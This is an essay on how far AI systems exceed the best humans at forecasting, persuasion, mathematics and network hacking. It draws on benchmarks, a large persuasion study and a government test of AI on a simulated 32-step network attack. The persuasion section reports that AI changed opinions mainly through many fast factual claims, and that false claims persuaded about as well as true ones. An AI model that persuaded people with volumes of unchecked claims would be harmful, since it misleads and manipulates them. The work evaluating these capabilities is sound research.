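Programs have sometimes crossed the range of human ability in only a few years. In the annual ImageNet competition, programs had to identify objects in photographs and could make five guesses for each. One trained person was wrong about 5% of the time, and another with less practice about 12%. The best program's error rate fell from about 12% in 2013 to under 4% in 2015, lower than either person's. Two people are, however, a very small sample of the human range.

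In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% of candidates on a simulated bar exam, the test American lawyers must pass, while the company's previous model had scored around the bottom 10%. The researcher Eric Martínez later argued that the comparison group contained many people who had already failed the exam, and estimated that GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile of a more typical group. The progress was still rapid, but the difference between the two estimates shows how much the apparent width of the human range depends on which people are included.

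Some people worried about AI make a stronger claim, that machines far surpass people almost as soon as they can do a task at all. Chess is a clear counterexample, and Go programs took about eight years to go from competent amateur play to far beyond the champions. The claim works better for narrowly defined jobs, where a program can go from useless to superhuman in one step for the company that needs it. If a company needs to find dogs in photographs with less than 10% error, it can't use a program with 12% error. The first program that is accurate enough will also be faster, cheaper and more tireless than any person.

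Broader work has no single standard of that kind. From 2020 to 2025, at least, AI systems were within the human range at writing software, better than beginners and worse than experts.

AI safety researchers disagree about how much a few years of roughly human-level AI would help. Some think people could study such systems, notice the danger and use them for safety research before much stronger ones arrived. Others doubt that this experience would carry over to a system powerful enough to defeat people. If AI moved slowly through the human range, people would have more time, but it could keep improving past the best humans, as chess engines did.

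## Beyond games: forecasting, persuasion, mathematics and hacking

Passing the best humans matters more at some tasks than at others. *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an essay on AI risk, argues that the dangerous point comes when AI agents are better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The skills it lists include predicting people and events, persuading others, and making and adjusting plans that last for years.

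That list includes forecasting and persuasion but not mathematics or hacking. Mathematics, however, supports much of technology, and hacking can give someone control of other people's computers. If these four tasks left as little room to improve on human performance as tic-tac-toe does, a machine that was better than everyone at them would gain little power.

### What a perfect forecaster would score

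The usual measure of a forecaster is the Brier score, the average squared error of their probabilities. Even a perfect forecaster can't average less than p(1 − p) on events with probability p. That is 0.25 for a coin toss, 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance, and about 0.01 for one with a 99% chance. The lowest possible score on a set of questions is the average of these minimums, so it depends on which questions the organisers choose.

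In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5, the best language model in their test, had a Brier score of 0.101. Even a perfect forecaster would average that score on events that each had about an 89% chance of happening. Better forecasting could have removed only about a tenth of GPT-4.5's error if the lowest possible score on the test's questions was 0.09, but 70% if it was 0.03.

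Nobody knows which is closer to the truth, because each election or war happens only once and nobody can observe its true probability. A forecaster who reliably beats the record shows that the limit is lower than the old record. A record that nobody beats may be at the limit, or people may not have found a better method.

Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study of superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. Looking 300 days ahead, they could tell which events would happen as reliably as ordinary forecasters could looking 60 days ahead. In a system where errors double every two days, forecasting 240 days further ahead would require starting information about 10^36 times more accurate. The events in these tournaments therefore can't become unpredictable in the way the weather does, so the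 chaos argument puts a weaker limit on forecasting them. The study doesn't show how much further ahead than superforecasters anyone could forecast.

### AI against the best human forecasters

Bastani and colleagues reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead of the best models. They mentioned the statistician Nate Silver's guess that AI would catch up in 10 to 15 years and the economist Tyler Cowen's guess that it would take one or two. Nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark.

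The top system came from the company Cassi AI. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and has another model weigh their reasoning. If the system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time.

ForecastBench has two kinds of questions. Dataset questions are about published statistics such as share prices, so they suit machines that can look up a lot of past data. Market questions come from prediction platforms and are often about one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, the first time a named system had done so.

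The comparison has a serious weakness because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and used a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer AI forecasts on different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this measures AI progress against old human forecasts. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute also acknowledges the problem and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

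Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous writer, raises a different problem with the market questions. ForecastBench gives entrants the market price, which is itself a forecast. By August 2026, 442 of its 527 forecasters had done worse than that price, and none had demonstrably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. An entrant that copied the price would therefore have been among the best, so a high rank on these questions is weak evidence of good judgment.

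Live contests avoid the problem of old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals from the forecasting website Metaculus with a team of the ten best bots. A negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bots' average score per question against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
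| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. But four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding many weaker forecasters made the result much worse.

AI has done better in another Metaculus contest, the seasonal Metaculus Cup. In September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in less than 150 hours with a couple of thousand dollars' worth of computing and data. It beat entries from four startups that had together raised more than $15 million.

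The cup was open to anyone, so its human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world. It also gave the most points to those who were closest to the truth for longest. This rewards updating every forecast as soon as news arrives, which a program can do more easily than a person with a job.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, argues that speed is AI's main advantage. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week. For one question, Preseen's program read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The author still finds AI judgment generally worse than human judgment, but thinks judgment matters less when a forecaster has time to look everything up, since people often rely on intuition because the full analysis would take too long.

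So far, the evidence suggests that machines forecast faster and more cheaply than human forecasters, with about the same accuracy. Hindustan Times reports that a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the company FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. For the price of one human forecast, an organisation could ask a machine a couple of thousand questions. It could check every step of a plan instead of only the most important one, even if no single forecast were more accurate.

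Some people have made money from these systems, which suggests that market prices leave room for improvement. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on events. This was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and a result picked out for being extreme probably owes something to luck. Traders can also choose the few questions where they think the price is wrong, whereas ForecastBench scores entrants on questions they didn't choose. Profits from trading are therefore compatible with Dominus's finding.

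Forecasting programs have clear room to improve. According to Telling the Future, they can't read some web pages, are sometimes overconfident, and miss connections that other forecasters would make. Their owners can also give a program only the information available before some past event, test it, change its instructions and test it again with no memory of the answer, which isn't possible with a human forecaster.

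Less ordinary questions remain harder for AI forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that in November 2026 experts still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, which ask how one event, such as an election result, would change the chance of another. Planners need such forecasts to compare what would happen under different decisions.

Long-range forecasts are difficult even to test, because nobody can score them for years. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's program whether colds would become half as common by 2040. After five minutes, the program put the chance at 7%.

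Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not forecast meaningfully better than trained people, and parity doesn't contradict that. The next few seasons will be a better test, because if people are already near the limit, the bots' score against professionals with the same time and tools should stay close to zero however much the underlying models improve.

### Persuading people in text conversations

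A perfect persuader would find the words that change each listener's mind the most. Nobody knows how large that change would be, and some people may be impossible to persuade in a short conversation. The only way to look for room for improvement is to see whether any persuader can do better than the most skilled people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI, without being told which, for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

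The researchers tried hard to find good human persuaders. They held a tournament with 1,154 ordinary people and kept roughly the best tenth. They also hired 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours. Another group was made up of professional canvassers from a British fundraising company, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best performers in these groups could win up to £1,000.

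| Human persuaders | Change in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Elite debaters changed opinions by 3.6 points more than ordinary people did, and AI changed them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 points, four points below the AI average in the first two experiments. Among listeners who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group that person came from. The best human persuaders were therefore not close to the limit of how persuasive a speaker can be in this setting.

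The coached debaters in the last row were 43 of the original 56. They spent another eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their old conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The gap between them and the AI, measured within each experiment, narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1.

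### Speed as the source of the advantage

Hackenburg and colleagues next limited the AI to about the debaters' message length and speed. Normally, it wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54 words. Under these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters vanished. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a 95% range from −1.7 to +1.6.

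The slowed AI even had more chances to speak, averaging 6.4 exchanges per conversation to the coached debaters' 4.7. Multiplying by average message length gives about 350 words per conversation for the AI and 280 for the debaters. If the AI had been much better at choosing what to say, it should have won. At full speed it wrote about 1,900 words, which would have taken a debater almost an hour.

Persuasiveness seems to have depended on the number of factual claims. AI made about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed, and across all the groups, those who made more claims were more persuasive. The effect grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims. Going from 12 to 37 claims, about 1.6 doublings, went with a rise of 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. Each additional claim therefore added less, but the AI still won easily because making more claims took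 it almost no effort.

Inaccurate claims correlated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones did, and listeners were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of the partner's claims were false.

According to these results, AI's advantage at changing opinions came from speed, and there was no sign that it made arguments people couldn't have made. But extra time or staff can't easily make up for slow replies in a conversation, since a listener won't wait an hour for each one. The experiment's rules also slowed the humans unnecessarily, because they couldn't paste prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, both of which a campaign worker could do. A team of debaters with a library of ready answers might do much better.

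In the fourth experiment, canvassers from the same company and AI tried to persuade listeners to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, for which the company had raised more than £800,000. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per listener and AI raised them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The researchers did not test a slowed AI here, so it is unclear whether speed explains the result.

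These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned listeners from the first three experiments again after five to ten months, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

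A single conversation therefore gave AI a lasting lead of about 1.5 points over people. Whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up is unknown. If they did, the side that could hold millions of conversations cheaply would have a much larger advantage than a single conversation gives. All the conversations were in writing and between strangers, so a friend, or a canvasser speaking face to face, might be more persuasive than the people in them were.

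Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion concerned only getting people to act against their own interests. Asking people to give away a few pence or change their minds about a policy is a much smaller request than asking them to hand over a password or control of a company. The experiments show that it's possible to outdo experts at ordinary persuasion, but they don't show that AI could talk people into anything.

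### Mathematics with known and unknown answers

AI has now reached the highest possible score on one of the hardest tests made of already solved mathematics problems, but mathematics itself has no highest score. People can always ask further questions, and there is no known limit to how useful the answers might be.

Tier 4 is the most difficult part of FrontierMath, a collection of mathematical problems from the research institute Epoch AI. When Epoch introduced the tier in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of the problems. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%. The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected the test and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, but the corrections couldn't plausibly account for most of the rise.

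The second score leaves only about one problem unsolved, so the test can no longer distinguish a system that is barely good enough from one that is far better. The same thing happened when researchers gave gifted children ordinary school tests. The result is also little evidence about ideas beyond human reach, since the people who set the problems knew the answers. It does show that a machine can now reliably do work that used to require specialists, probably across more fields than any one specialist has mastered.

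Open problems are a better test of new ability in the strict sense, because solving one means doing something that nobody is known to have done. In one trial on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, AI solved two within a fixed budget. That success rate of about 3% is far below 97.6%, but no human was known to have solved any of the 68.

Neither percentage measures headroom by itself. The test problems were easy enough for someone to have solved, and the open problems were the ones left unsolved. A machine slightly better than mathematicians could score almost 100% on the first kind and a few per cent on the second. So could a machine that was no better than mathematicians but was set to work on problems they had neglected. Erdős posed so many problems that some of the open ones may have received little attention.

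To separate these explanations, we would need to know how long good mathematicians had spent on each problem and whether the solution used an idea that surprised them. A solution to a famous problem that experts had worked on for decades would be much stronger evidence than a solution to an obscure one. Telling the Future cites the fact that AI can now solve important open problems as a reason to stop doubting that language models can produce insights near the frontier of knowledge.

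The fixed budget also matters because mathematicians can check a proof once it is found. If each attempt at a problem had an independent 3% chance of success, 100 attempts would produce at least one proof about 95% of the time. The failed attempts would do no harm beyond using up some of the budget. So an unreliable machine can be very useful in mathematics if its proofs are easy to check. But more attempts won't help with a problem the machine has no chance of solving.

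### A network attack in 32 steps

Failure is usually less harmless in hacking, because a failed attempt may alert the defenders. The best possible result also depends on the target. Even a perfectly skilled attacker can't break into a system with no reachable weakness, while a beginner may break into a badly protected one. The room to improve on human hacking therefore depends on how many weaknesses people have overlooked.

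The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, measures how far they get in a simulated network attack with 32 steps. At first no system finished it, but by 2026 the best systems sometimes did.

To anyone who looks only at completed attacks, this is a new ability. It is new for machines rather than for the world, because the exercise follows a sequence of steps that people designed. The change may also have required only modest improvements at each step. If every step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and any failure ends the attempt, then the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. Half of all attempts survive for

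n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps. The table applies both formulas.

| Success at each step | Steps that half of attempts survive | Chance of completing 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 7 | 3% |
| 95% | 14 | 19% |
| 98% | 34 | 52% |
| 99% | 69 | 72% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 97% |

A system that succeeds at 80% of steps would finish about once in 1,260 attempts, so a tester who tried ten times would almost certainly report that it never finishes. A system that succeeds at 95% of steps would finish about one time in five. This gap can arise even if the better system knows no technique that the weaker one lacks.

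The last two rows show why small differences near perfection can matter. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to the success rate at each step, but it makes the typical attempt last ten times as many steps. Halving the rate of mistakes roughly doubles the number of steps, however rare mistakes already are. So people can find diminishing returns on a task when they measure single steps but not when they measure completed projects.

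### Testing whether small gains add up

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about language models, pointing out that the length of task a model can finish could keep doubling even as its accuracy at each step improved by less and less.

They tested the idea with a task that required almost no planning or knowledge. Each model received a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn it got one word, looked up the number, and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts.

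Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although both did almost equally well on the first turn. A one-turn test would have missed most of the difference.

The researchers then gave leading models of 2025 many words at once, let them write out their reasoning, and found the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. The formula, with 0.8 in place of 0.5, gives one mistake in about 9,800 steps for GPT-5 and one in about 540 for Gemini. Their accuracy per step differed by less than 0.2 percentage points (99.99% and 99.81%), but GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times longer.

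This is clear evidence that reliability compounds, at least in a task where each step is nearly the same, but it is poor evidence about intelligence in general. An ordinary calculator program could add up a list of any length, and that wouldn't suggest it could run a company. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for carrying out long real-world tasks.

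### When errors don't simply compound

The formula assumes that steps are independent and equally difficult, and that mistakes can't be repaired. Real tasks often break all three assumptions, which can make long projects easier or harder than the formula predicts.

Long tasks are easier for a system that can recover from its mistakes. Suppose a system makes a mistake at 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten before they do any damage. Its effective error rate falls to 0.1%, and half of its attempts get through 693 steps without a damaging mistake, instead of 69. Checking its work helps as much as making a tenth as many mistakes. A person who plans for years relies on the same kind of correction, since nobody gets thousands of decisions right the first time.

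But mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues put wrong totals into the record of a model's earlier answers, its later answers became less accurate, even though they didn't penalise it for starting from a wrong total. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but models trained to reason before answering didn't have the problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The effect matters most in projects that could survive a few mistakes, because if the first mistake ruins the project, later ones make no difference.

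Mistakes may also cluster in particular tasks. Imagine two systems that each get 99% of steps right on average. One makes its mistakes at random and completes a project of 100 steps 37% of the time. The other completes 99% of projects without a mistake and fails at every step of the rest, because they involve something it can't do. The first system can often succeed by trying again, but the second will fail at the same projects every time.

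A single hard step has a similar effect. If 31 of the 32 steps in an attack succeed 99% of the time and the last succeeds 10% of the time, the chance of completing all 32 is about 7%. The simple formula, applied to the average success rate of 96%, gives 29%. Raising the hard step's success rate from 10% to 90% raises the chance of finishing from 7% to 66%, with no improvement in the other steps.

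A system that completes a multi-step attack for the first time may have become slightly more reliable at every step, or it may have learned to do one step it previously couldn't. The number of completed attacks doesn't distinguish these cases, but testers could tell them apart by starting the system at different points in the attack and recording how often it completes each step.
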